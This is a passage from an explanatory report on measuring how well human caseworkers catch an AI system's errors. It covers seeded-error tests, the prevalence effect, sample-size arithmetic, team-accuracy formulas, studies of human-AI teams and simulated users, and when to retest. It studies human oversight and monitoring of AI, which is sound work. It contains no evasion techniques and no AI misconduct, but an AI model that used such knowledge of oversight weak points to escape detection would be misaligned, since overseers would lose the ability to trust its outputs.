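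An earlier report, the NRC's *Integrated System Validation*, names four kinds of validity that a test needs before it can predict real performance. For the agency, this means that the test screen and workload match the real ones, the catch rate measures what matters to claimants, neither the order of files nor the briefing distorts the result, and the test includes enough people and errors to support the conclusion.

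In a paper in NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory found no specific guidance on how many crews to test and little basis for deciding how many scenarios to use. A plant has few crews, and operators who helped with the design can't take part. Because random assignment evens out differences only in large samples, the NRC prefers to balance the scenarios across crews deliberately.

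The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes human-systems integration (fitting the system to the people who work with it) and calibrated trust among the areas to test. It advises test teams to start early in development and warns that fast configuration changes make it hard to generalise from any one test. The department's measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature", according to its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). That guidebook excludes business systems and decision aids that do not physically act, so it wouldn't cover a military version of the agency's AI.

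Researchers outside the department make similar complaints. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, say that testing has focused on the technical product and neglected how it fits with its operators. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, argue that traditional human factors tests need adapting because AI needs continued evaluation after deployment.

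The agency can borrow rules on participants, training and realism from the device and nuclear regulators, but it has to work out for itself how large the test should be.

### Participants, training and the version under test

The NRC wants a sample that varies as the workforce does, for example in experience, qualifications and age. It excludes designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen because they perform well. FDA excludes the manufacturer's employees, except in the rare cases where they are the only users. It also wants participants who live in the United States, because clinical practice, units and language differ elsewhere. The benefits agency should be equally wary of a vendor's test on caseworkers who apply another country's benefit rules.

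At the agency, the simplest safeguard is to draw names at random from new and experienced staff in each office. Managers shouldn't choose substitutes for people who decline, because they will tend to send their best people or whoever they can most easily spare.

The two regulators differ slightly on training. The NRC wants participants to practise until their performance stops improving, because a crew still learning the screens would do worse than an experienced one. FDA wants participants to get the same training as real users, even if that is none, and then a break before the test, because people forget. The break can last an hour or several days. The caseworkers' agency could test them when they would normally start working alone, perhaps two weeks after the course. Nobody should practise on the seeded errors.

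FDA does not accept a promise of "additional training" as the remedy for a failed test without new data showing that the training works. The agency should require the same kind of evidence from its own training department.

The result applies to one combination of model, settings, screen and instructions, so the agency has to record all of them. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the agency will have two small tests instead of one. For recommendations, the agency can easily avoid this by saving the AI's outputs beforehand and showing everybody the same ones. This doesn't work for an agent that responds to what the caseworker does, so the vendor has to freeze the agent's version until the test is over.

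Test conditions should also include the ordinary pressures of the job. The NRC expects a simulator to copy the noise, the lighting and even displays that the scenario doesn't need, because these can affect how people use the rest. It also notes that a test may be limited if it has no conflicts between productivity and safety. This would be a serious limitation at the agency, since the daily quota is probably the main reason caseworkers skip checks. The test should therefore keep the quota and the phone calls.

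### Where seeded errors come from

The most realistic errors to use are ones the AI itself made. The agency can run the current version on closed files and keep the wrong recommendations, along with the reasons the AI gave for them. At an error rate of 5%, the agency needs about 1,200 files to get 60 errors, and two senior caseworkers have to agree on the right outcome for each file.

Appeals are a cheaper source, but they contain only errors that someone noticed and contested. Unnoticed errors are probably harder to spot, so a test built from appeals would make caseworkers look better than they are.

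The agency can also create artificial errors by altering correct outputs, for instance by counting a one-off payment as monthly income. This may be the only way to include severe but very rare errors in the test. The main risk is that the alteration leaves traces. If someone changes "grant" to "refuse" but leaves the AI's reasons for a grant on the screen, a caseworker can catch the error without opening the file. To check for this, the agency can mix real and artificial errors and ask a caseworker who isn't in the test to tell them apart. If the caseworker does much better than chance, the artificial errors need more work.

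Errors can also be too obvious. After a few absurd recommendations, participants may start to check everything, which they would have no reason to do at work. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a model less accurate when its mistake was on an easy task than when it was on a hard one. The mix of easy and hard errors, and of wrong refusals and wrong grants, should therefore match what the AI produces in practice. Rare severe errors can go into a separate set with its own score.

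The order of the errors may also matter. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but a visible failure seems to make people more careful for only a short time. A test that puts a glaring error before each subtle one would therefore overstate the catch rate. The agency should place the errors at random and vary their order between caseworkers.

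### The prevalence effect

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people who label cases for AI systems. As targets became more common, miss rates fell and false alarm rates rose. In one study, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of cases, and had false alarm rates above 50% when targets made up 90%.

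This is awkward for the agency, because seeding many errors is the obvious way to save time. With errors in half of the files, a caseworker could face 30 errors in half a day. But the catch rate would probably be much higher than in ordinary work, where the AI is wrong in 5% of cases. Several remedies are possible:

- Test at the real rate. Thirty errors then require 600 files, or five days at 120 files a day. For 20 caseworkers that is 100 working days.
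- Test at a higher rate and measure the difference. With errors in 20% of files, the same 30 errors need only 150 files. A smaller group does the test at both rates, and the agency uses the gap to adjust everyone's results. For example, if caseworkers catch 85% of errors and wrongly reject 10% of correct outputs at the higher rate, and their cutoff is 0.3 stricter at the real rate with the same d′, the catch rate in ordinary work would be about 77%.
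- Reduce the effect itself. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection when targets became rare again. If the agency gives caseworkers such a warm-up before the test, it has to give them one at work too.

Adding more reviewers is a less reliable remedy. In the labelling study, combining several people's judgements reduced misses in most conditions, but failed where individuals missed more than half of the targets. This is because a majority vote misses an error whenever most of the reviewers miss it. If three people each miss 30% of errors independently, the vote misses 22%, but if each misses 60%, it misses 65%. The agency could instead hold a file whenever any one of the three objects, which would cut the 65% to 22% but also hold up many more correct decisions.

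For most purposes I would expect the second remedy to be the practical one.

Measuring 20 caseworkers at the higher rate takes about 25 working days instead of 100, which leaves time to put five or six of them through both versions.

### A baseline without the AI

The baseline separates misses that the AI caused from misses on hard files, but caseworkers shouldn't decide the same file twice, since they might remember it. The usual solution is to split the files into two sets of similar difficulty. Half the caseworkers decide the first set alone and the second with the AI, and the other half do the reverse. Half of each group starts without the AI, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions about equally.

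If caseworkers have used the AI for two years, they may be out of practice at deciding cases alone, as Bainbridge would predict. A baseline taken now could make the AI look more helpful than it is. An agency buying its first system should record the baseline before switching it on.

### How many seeded errors one person needs

If a caseworker's true catch rate is 90%, the chance of catching 29 errors in a row is 0.9^29, or 4.7%. With a lower true rate, the chance is smaller. So 29 catches without a miss support a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Twenty-eight are not quite enough, because 0.9^28 is 5.2%. For the agency's 80% gate, 14 catches in a row are enough.

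A rule that allows no misses needs fewer test cases, but it fails many good caseworkers. The table compares three tests for the 80% gate. In each, a caseworker whose true catch rate is exactly 80% has less than a 5% chance of passing.

| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Someone who catches 90% passes | Someone who catches 95% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% | 49% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% | 81% |
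| 60 | 6 | 61% | 97% |

With 14 errors in the test, about three out of four caseworkers with a true catch rate of 90% would fail, even though that rate is well above the gate. With 60 errors, most would pass, but the test would take 300 files even if a fifth of them contained errors. The agency could start with a short test and give more files to anyone whose result is unclear. It would need to work out the pass rule for both stages together, because otherwise the second stage would give people another chance to pass by luck.

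### Why 600 trials may be worth only 154

Suppose 20 caseworkers each review 30 seeded errors and together catch 85% of the 600. The margin of error is larger than the roughly 2.9 percentage points that 600 independent trials would give, because how many of the 30 errors each caseworker catches depends on how careful they are.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this clustering. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. With m errors per person:

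effective number of trials = total trials ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is .1, the 600 trials give about as much information as 154 independent trials (600 ÷ 3.9), and the margin grows to 5.6 points. At this catch rate, a correlation of .1 means that caseworkers' true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is quite plausible in an office.

Accounting for clustering can change whether the caseworkers pass as a group. Suppose the agency requires the whole interval to lie above 80%. The caseworkers pass if the agency ignores clustering and gets an interval of 82% to 88%, but fail if it accounts for clustering and gets 79% to 91%.

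More people help much more than more errors per person:

| Caseworkers | Errors each | Total trials | Effective trials | Margin at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 154 | 5.6 points |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 174 | 5.3 points |
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 308 | 4.0 points |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 316 | 3.9 points |

The agency won't know ρ in advance, so it should estimate ρ from a pilot and plan for a somewhat higher value. With only 20 people, a more exact calculation gives a slightly wider margin of about 6.0 points.

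Results also cluster by error. If all 20 caseworkers see the same 30 errors and five happen to be easy, everyone's score goes up. O'Hara makes the same point about nuclear plant tests, where both the crews and the scenarios are samples from larger sets. The agency should build several sets of errors and give different sets to different caseworkers.

### Certifying a person, a course or a screen

| Decision | Participants | Comparison | What the result supports |
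|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a caseworker | That caseworker, with about 60 errors | The 80% gate | A claim about this person on this system |
| Qualify a training course | Two random groups of trainees, with about 30 errors each | The new course against the old one | A claim about the average effect of the course |
| Approve an interface | A representative sample who use both screens | The new screen against the old one | A claim about the average effect of the screen |

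To certify a caseworker, the agency needs to test that person on many errors. It can't rely on the office average, because a caseworker might catch only 60% of errors in an office that averages 85%.

To compare two versions of a course, the agency needs many people and should assign them to the versions at random. If keen staff volunteer for the new course, their enthusiasm could explain the better result. The agency needs about 33 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 85%, assuming 30 errors per person and a ρ of .1. If each group has only one trainer, the test can't separate the effect of the course from that of the trainer.

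To compare two interfaces, the same caseworkers should use both screens, with different files and in balanced order, so that differences between people largely cancel out. If 20 caseworkers each review 30 errors on each screen, the margin of error for the difference between the screens is about 3.8 points. With two separate groups of 20, it would be about 8.0. The smaller margin assumes that people who do well on one screen do equally well on the other, which might not hold for a radically different design.

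A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two screens are equally safe. O'Hara notes that validation teams usually guard against seeing differences that aren't there, which makes them more likely to miss real ones, and discusses a proposal to test for practical equivalence instead. The agency would decide beforehand how large a drop it could accept, say three points, and approve the new screen only if the data rule out a larger one.

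### Running the sessions and interpreting the results

A pilot with people who won't take part in the main test helps find unclear instructions and broken files. In the main sessions, every caseworker should hear the same briefing, because small hints from test staff can change how people behave. The NRC also wants written rules on when staff may step in. The FDA doesn't allow participants to think aloud in a final test, since they wouldn't do so at work.

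The software should log how long the operator spends on each file. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task and to pause typing more. Physiological measures varied too much between people to be of much use as a general sign of oversight.

The debrief comes after the last file so that the questions don't give participants hints. FDA recommends asking open, neutral questions about every error and every close call, in which someone makes a mistake but recovers in time. In its hypothetical example, a confusing menu leads three people to start flushing an infusion pump's tubing before disconnecting it from the patient. Two others do the task correctly but say in the interviews that the same menu confused them, which a score alone would not have shown.

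Participants can't be relied on to judge their own performance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's outcomes did not correct their overconfidence.

The test itself causes some misses. In FDA's example, someone doesn't check an expiry date because they don't expect a test to contain expired parts. The agency running the test may exclude such misses, but someone who doesn't know the scores should decide which ones. If there are many, the test was too unrealistic and the agency should repeat it. A second analyst should also check the calculations, as the NRC recommends.

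### Signs of a bad test

Vendors will offer the agency studies of their own. Suppose one reports that operators caught 92% of errors in 600 trials. Several things would make that figure nearly worthless:

- The participants were developers. They know where the model is weak, and they don't have a queue of claimants waiting.
- The test staff announced the errors. People who are told to find the mistakes in a set of files will search harder than people who are told to clear them. It is fair to tell staff that they are taking a test, but not how many errors it contains or what kind.
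- There was no baseline. If the same people would have caught 97% of the problems without the AI's recommendation, 92% is a bad result.
- Somebody chose the threshold afterwards. A pass mark of 90% looks rigorous beside a score of 92%, but the vendor might have picked 85% if the score had been 87%. A dated test plan would settle the matter.
- The study counts trials but not people. If five operators did 120 trials each and ρ was .1, the 600 trials are worth about 47, and the margin around the 92% is nearly eight points.

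## Combining operator results with machine learning evaluation

The benefits agency now has an error rate for its AI, and a catch rate and a false rejection rate for each caseworker. Claimants, however, get decisions that the AI and a caseworker produce together. A benchmark score leaves out this joint result, but the agency can estimate it with a short calculation. (The agency's figures are illustrative, as before.)

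### From model accuracy to team accuracy

Suppose the AI handles 1,000 files and gets 50 of them wrong. Operator A, who caught 75% of wrong outputs and rejected 10% of correct ones in the agency's test, then reviews all 1,000. On average, A misses 12.5 of the 50 errors and rejects 95 of the 950 correct recommendations. If A corrects every error caught, but every rejected correct recommendation leads to a wrong decision, the team makes 107.5 wrong decisions. Its accuracy is about 89%, compared with 95% for the AI alone.

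The assumption about rejected recommendations is harsh. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation still has to decide the case, and will often arrive at the answer the AI gave. A more general formula is:

wrong decisions = E × (1 − H × r) + C × F × s

E is the number of wrong outputs, C is the number of correct outputs, H is the catch rate, and F is the false rejection rate. The operator corrects a share r of the caught errors, and a share s of the wrongly rejected outputs end in a wrong decision.

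| Caught errors put right (r) | Wrong rejections that end badly (s) | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 107.5 | 89.3% |
| 100% | 39% | about 50 | 95% |
| 80% | 20% | 39 | 96.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 22 | 97.8% |

So if A repairs every caught error, the team beats the AI only when s is below about 39%. The agency can measure r and s in the operator test by checking the final decision on each file as well as the click on "accept" or "reject".

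A more accurate AI is harder for the team to outperform. If the AI is wrong on only 10 files in 1,000, A catches 7.5 errors but rejects 99 correct recommendations, so the team does better than the AI alone only if s is below 7.6%. A false rejection rate that is harmless with the current model could make decisions worse after the next upgrade.

The formula also helps to compare operators. Operator B, with a catch rate of 90% and a false rejection rate of 40%, misses only five errors but rejects 380 correct recommendations. With r at 100% and s at 10%, B has 43 wrong decisions and A has 22. B has fewer than A only if s is below about 3%. The agency might still prefer B if missed errors are much more harmful than the wrong decisions B adds, though it would also have to pay for the time B spends on 425 rejected files.

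### When people and AI fail on the same files

This calculation assumes that the errors in the test resemble those at work. The operator and the AI don't have to err independently, because H comes from files that the AI got wrong. Suppose half of the seeded errors were on easy files, where A caught 95%, and half on hard files, where A caught 55%, for an average of 75%. At work, 40 of the AI's 50 errors might be on hard files, because illegible letters and complicated family situations lead both people and models to make mistakes. A would then catch 31.5 errors, or 63%, and miss 18.5 instead of 12.5.

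Estimating the catch rate from how well caseworkers do alone would be a worse mistake. Caseworkers who decide 90% of all files correctly unaided might get only 60% right among the files the AI gets wrong, even without a wrong recommendation to mislead them.

### Model scores and team results

Several studies suggest that the better model doesn't always produce the better team, so testing the model alone may not be enough to choose between systems.

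Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Users often left out details the model needed or didn't use its correct suggestions. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

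In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people use a chatbot to answer 396 exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, taken from a standard benchmark. GPT-4o alone scored 25 percentage points higher than a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. With users, the difference shrank to nine points, or five if people first attempted the question themselves. An organisation that chose between the two models on the benchmark alone would have overestimated what it gained from the stronger one.

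Chang and colleagues also looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone always got right. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the user had asked something different from the original question. Caseworkers can cause this kind of failure when they question the AI about a file, but not when they only accept or reject its output.

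*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) offers a broader comparison, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarises the results, working together reduced performance on decisions and improved it on creating content. Teams also tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, and better than either alone when the person was. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain.

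Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor that covers only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. It draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and finds a similar pattern:

| Comparison | Mainly older AI (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

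If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.53 means a random person with AI outscores a random person without it about 65% of the time. A difference of −0.35 means the better solo performer beats the team about 60% of the time.

Results differ widely between experiments, so these averages can't predict the result at a particular agency. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The comparison with the better solo performer is also slightly unfair to teams, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck.

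The experiments may also have been too short for people to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) examines whether missing feedback explains part of the loss in the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. That would be relevant to the agency, whose caseworkers rarely find out whether a decision was right.

Teams of people and AI can do well in practice. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* the full results of a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 Swedish women. AI software rated the risk on each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskiest. With AI, radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and they raised no more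 false alarms. Interim results had shown 44% less reading work. Cancers that emerged between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

The trial tested the whole workflow that a hospital would adopt, including the rule for how many people read each scan. It didn't measure the software alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on it. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI split the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for new experiments, since such studies may differ in other ways.

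### Speed

A study with operators can easily take months, because researchers have to get ethics approval, recruit and train participants, and find time in their schedules. Vendors can update a model every few weeks, so the version tested may have been replaced by the time the results arrive. Official test methods can lag even further behind, and the Pentagon's manual still excludes generative AI.

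*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) suggests shared platforms where many developers could run studies with people, and points to the market that recruits participants for clinical trials. *AutoAnalysis* speeds up a different step by using agents to look for new papers on a schedule and update the averages, but somebody still has to run the experiments.

The agency can save time by retesting only what has changed. Suppose the updated AI makes 30 errors per 1,000 files, 20 of which the old version also made. If the screen and the AI's explanations look the same, the caseworkers' catch rate on those 20 is probably still about right, and the agency could build a short test around the ten new errors. If the new version explains its mistakes more persuasively, the old catch rate no longer applies, even to the 20 familiar errors.

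### Sample size

A model can process 5,000 test files overnight. If it gets 5% of them wrong, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. Operator A's false rejection rate of 10% comes from 160 files, and its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 16%. In 1,000 new files, A might therefore wrongly reject between about 60 and 150. Almost all the uncertainty in the team's accuracy comes from the operator, and running the model on another 50,000 files would not reduce it.

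Testing a model on thousands of files also shows only how it does on similar files. Conclusions about how similar people would do have to come from the dozens of people tested. The Swedish trial included a huge number of women, but far fewer radiologists read their scans.

Evaluators can get more participants by hiring them online. Chang and colleagues recruited 650 crowdworkers for their main study and gave each a small batch of questions, which let them cover hundreds of questions with many different users. But crowdworkers may not behave like trained staff, and in the 2026 meta-analysis they tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. For the agency, 40 caseworkers with a few files each would probably be more informative than 400 crowdworkers.

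### How each field treats people

Machine learning evaluations often use people as a baseline. Kulveit and colleagues describe the convention that a problem counts as solved once a system working alone beats a human score. Such a result could help the agency decide whether to automate a task, but it doesn't show whether a person would notice the system's remaining mistakes.

People also supply the answers used for scoring, and their mistakes can hide the errors an overseer should catch. Suppose caseworkers have misread the same rule for years, and the agency scores the AI against their past decisions. An AI that repeats the mistake is marked correct, and so is a caseworker who accepts it. For at least a sample of files, the agency needs answers from someone who checks the rule itself.

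When several people label the same item differently, evaluators commonly take a majority vote and treat the disagreement as noise. In an operator test, the differences between people are often the result. An average catch rate of 80% could mean that everybody catches about 80%, or that half the office catches 95% and the other half 65%. In the first case, the office might need a better screen. In the second, it needs to find out what its stronger operators do differently.

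Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that human variability makes benchmarks noisy and hard to reproduce. They recommend standard remedies, such as having the same people work in several conditions, and suggest using the variation to test how well an AI adapts to different users. They also call people's skill at working with AI a particularly important confounding variable and say measuring it is a good place to start. Without this measurement, a vendor could make a model look better by recruiting more skilled participants.

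### What evaluations leave out of their reports

The evidence often lacks one of the figures needed for a fair comparison. Of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis*, only 171 came with a score for the AI alone, so for the other 91% nobody can tell whether the person added anything to the AI. Model reports tend to give a detailed score for the AI but nothing about its users.

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) takes a first step by having evaluators state, before testing begins, who will use a system, how, and under what conditions. Experts then grade the system's responses one by one. For example, a chatbot for measles advice might pass because it asks about vaccination, but its grade does not depend on whether the user understands the question or follows the advice.

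Kulveit and colleagues want developers to publish results for people working with a model next to its solo scores. For a system like the agency's, a useful report would fit into a few lines:

- the model version and its error rate
- who the operators were, what training they had and how long they had used the system
- how much time they had per file
- their catch rate and false rejection rate, with intervals
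- the accuracy of final decisions for the team, the AI alone and the operators alone.

With these figures a buyer could redo the team calculation for its own error rate and its own costs.

### Evaluation in tiers

Testing every version of a model with real operators would be far too expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Developers would run every model through ordinary benchmarks, which are fast and cheap. They would use surrogates, such as simulated people, to improve how the system works with its users. They would test with real participants when a system approaches deployment, or when researchers need a first measurement of team performance in a new field.

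The paper suggests a first study in which software developers fix real issues from open-source projects. Some would work alone and others with an AI, either side by side or by handing work over to it. In another condition, the AI would work alone. Evaluators would measure solved issues, code quality, time, and whether people accepted and overrode the AI at the right moments. They would also test people without AI before and after the study to see whether they had learned anything. For jobs where someone supervises an AI, the paper would put more weight on error detection and sustained attention.

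Testing in tiers saves money, but the cheaper first tier can reject the model that would leave fewer errors after human review. Suppose model X is wrong on 30 files in 1,000 and model Y on 50. X's errors look plausible, so caseworkers catch 40% of them, but they catch 80% of Y's, which are easier to spot. That leaves 18 uncaught errors with X and ten with Y. An agency that kept only the top benchmark scorer would choose X and never learn that Y does better with caseworkers. It should use the first tier to reject clearly inadequate models, then carry several of the rest forward.

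Tests with real participants also need realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists in controlled tests but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers studying it found the obstacles only when they visited the clinics, and they argued for field research before and alongside the technical tests.

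### Can simulated users stand in for operators?

Simulated users would make the middle tier very cheap. Developers already use them to test AI agents, with one language model playing a customer and another handling the request. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

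The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to give all the details at once and complain less when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which draws on 909 real conversations, also reports that simulated users are too polite and write messages that are too long, and finds that profiles of a user's knowledge and writing style help. But instructions alone may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues prompted one simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

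*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that an agent's success rate could differ by nearly nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Agents succeeded at 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated users represented the second group less accurately.

Some of the mismatch in that study probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. The agent had failed the hardest tasks in all five simulated runs, but it succeeded on them 30.8% of the time with American participants. An agent may fail a task five times in a row by chance, so its success rate on these tasks was likely to rise somewhat with any new set of users, real or simulated.

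All these simulators play customers, whereas an operator has to decide whether to accept an AI's output. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) studies a decision closer to the operator's. In an earlier experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with more or less confidence, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Wang and Hu gave language models the same choice and compared how often the models and the people relied on the AI across 15 combinations of subject and wording.

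The best model was off by 22.5 percentage points on average, only a little better than guessing the overall human average every time, which would have been off by 27.2 points. One small model never relied on the AI, while another relied on hesitantly worded answers to college mathematics 83% of the time, compared with 15% for people. All the models were fairly old and openly available. Newer ones may do better, but that would need to be tested.

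Training simulators on real behaviour helps somewhat. Before training, the simulator that Chang and colleagues built for *ChatBench* made too few human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well users would do. After they trained it on real conversations, the correlation between its accuracy on new questions and that of real users rose from about .4 to about .64. But the model's accuracy without a user also correlated with real users' accuracy, at .49 for GPT-4o and .61 for Llama-3.1-8b. For Llama-3.1-8b, the trained simulator was therefore hardly more informative than a plain benchmark.

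Attempts to simulate participants in other experiments have had similar trouble. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that GPT-4o could not accurately reproduce the behaviour of 30 people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reruns published experiments with simulated participants, also finds that they fall short.

A simulated caseworker doesn't get tired and will check the fourth attachment as carefully as the first, which would make the catch rate too high. But if it runs on a model similar to the AI under test, it may miss the same errors as that AI, including ones that any experienced caseworker would see, which would make the catch rate too low.

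The agency can check this with data it already has. It could give the simulator the files that 20 caseworkers have reviewed, then compare which errors the simulator and the caseworkers miss, and whether both do better on the same screen. If the results largely agree, the agency could use the simulator to narrow ten screen designs down to two and test those with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend much the same approach for agents, with a smaller human study that covers easy and hard tasks. None of this would help the agency certify a caseworker, because the simulator has no information about how that person works.

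### The competence shadow

Team results also depend on who does what, and in which order. Singh and Szajnfarber simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield, where a person or an AI judges from drone footage whether each road is clear and chooses the route. They varied surroundings such as map size and mine density, and how the person and the AI shared the work, for example whether the person had to approve the AI's judgement or the AI could override the person. Changing only the division of work, with the same technical performance, changed the results significantly, and some arrangements fell outside the range between a person alone and an AI alone. A larger map also changed how some arrangements compared with the others. The simulated people followed simple rules, so the arrangements might rank differently with real operators.

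*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) offers a mathematical model of why it matters whether the human or the AI works first. The model concerns safety engineers who list everything that could go wrong with a product, such as a care robot. If an AI writes the first list, the engineer checks its items and thinks less about what is missing. Siddique calls this narrowing of human reasoning the competence shadow. Caseworkers face the same risk when they have to notice a relevant fact that the AI left out.

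In the model, four effects each reduce the reviewer's ability to find what the AI missed. Siddique assumes that:

- the AI's way of framing the problem leaves 80% of that ability
- time spent checking the AI's items leaves 30% of what remains
- self-doubt about findings the AI didn't make leaves 70% of that
- shorter deadlines leave 60% of that.

Multiplied together, these leave about 10%. Suppose an engineer alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65%. If the engineer reviews the AI's list, the expected share is:

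0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The engineer with AI finds 68% of the hazards, 17 points less than without it. Siddique compares this with three other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| AI drafts, one person reviews | 68% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then someone merges the lists | 88% |
| A person does the analysis, and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
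| A person does the analysis first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The 88% isn't comparable with the other figures because it relies on three analysts. With one analyst, the same formula gives 84%, so the apparent gain over an engineer working alone becomes a slight loss. Reviewing an AI draft would reach about 73% with three reviewers, so separate work still beats it by about 15 points with equal numbers of people.

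Siddique also makes an arithmetic error in stating that reviewing an AI draft is no worse than working alone once the AI finds at least 74% of the hazards. The formula gives about 84% under the stated assumptions. An organisation that relied on the lower figure could switch to reviewing AI drafts too early.

The assumptions matter even more. Siddique chose the four percentages as plausible illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Multiplying them treats the effects as independent, although short deadlines probably also make people spend less time searching for what is missing. The model assumes that 12% of hazards lie in blind spots that the people and the AI share, but it disadvantages working separately by applying this only to that arrangement. It also counts only hazards found, so a list full of false alarms would score as well as a precise one.

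The ranking is still worth testing because it agrees with a well-documented result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* mentions that combining independent human and AI judgements statistically tends to beat either alone. The agency could have half its caseworkers note the relevant facts in each file before the recommendation appears, then compare how often they and colleagues who see the recommendation at once catch omitted facts. It would also have to count the extra time. If the notes add a minute to a five-minute check, a caseworker at 80% utilisation can handle 56 files a day instead of 67.

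## Keeping qualifications valid after deployment

A caseworker who passes the agency's test in March has shown that they can catch the errors of one version of the AI, on one screen, in the kinds of files that came in that month. The vendor may later replace the model with one that makes different mistakes. The cases may also change, such as when a new housing benefit brings in documents that neither the AI nor the caseworker has seen. The caseworker may lose practice in working out entitlements, as Bainbridge predicted, or come to trust the AI more after months of good recommendations and check them less.

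The agency can see a new model or a new benefit coming. Nobody announces that they have lost practice or started to check less, so the agency needs regular checks and live monitoring as well as a rule for retesting after changes. (Its figures are illustrative, as before.)

### When to retest

A full retest makes sense when a change could affect how well operators notice errors in general. A short check is enough when the change adds a limited set of new errors, or when an operator has had a limited gap in practice. If the outputs, the screen and the job stay the same, the agency doesn't need to do anything.

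| What happened | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor fixed a bug, and 1,000 saved files get the same recommendations and reasons as before | Nothing |
| A new model version makes some new errors, but the screen and the style of explanation are the same | Short check on the new errors |
| A new benefit or type of document arrives | Short check on those files, with a few questions about the rules |
| A caseworker returns after three months away | Short check |
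| A year has passed with no other reason to test | Short check |
| The screen or the style of explanation changes | Full retest, starting with a sample of caseworkers |
| Caseworkers start to supervise an agent instead of reviewing recommendations | Full retest of everyone |
| Live monitoring shows a fall that nothing else explains | Full retest of those affected |

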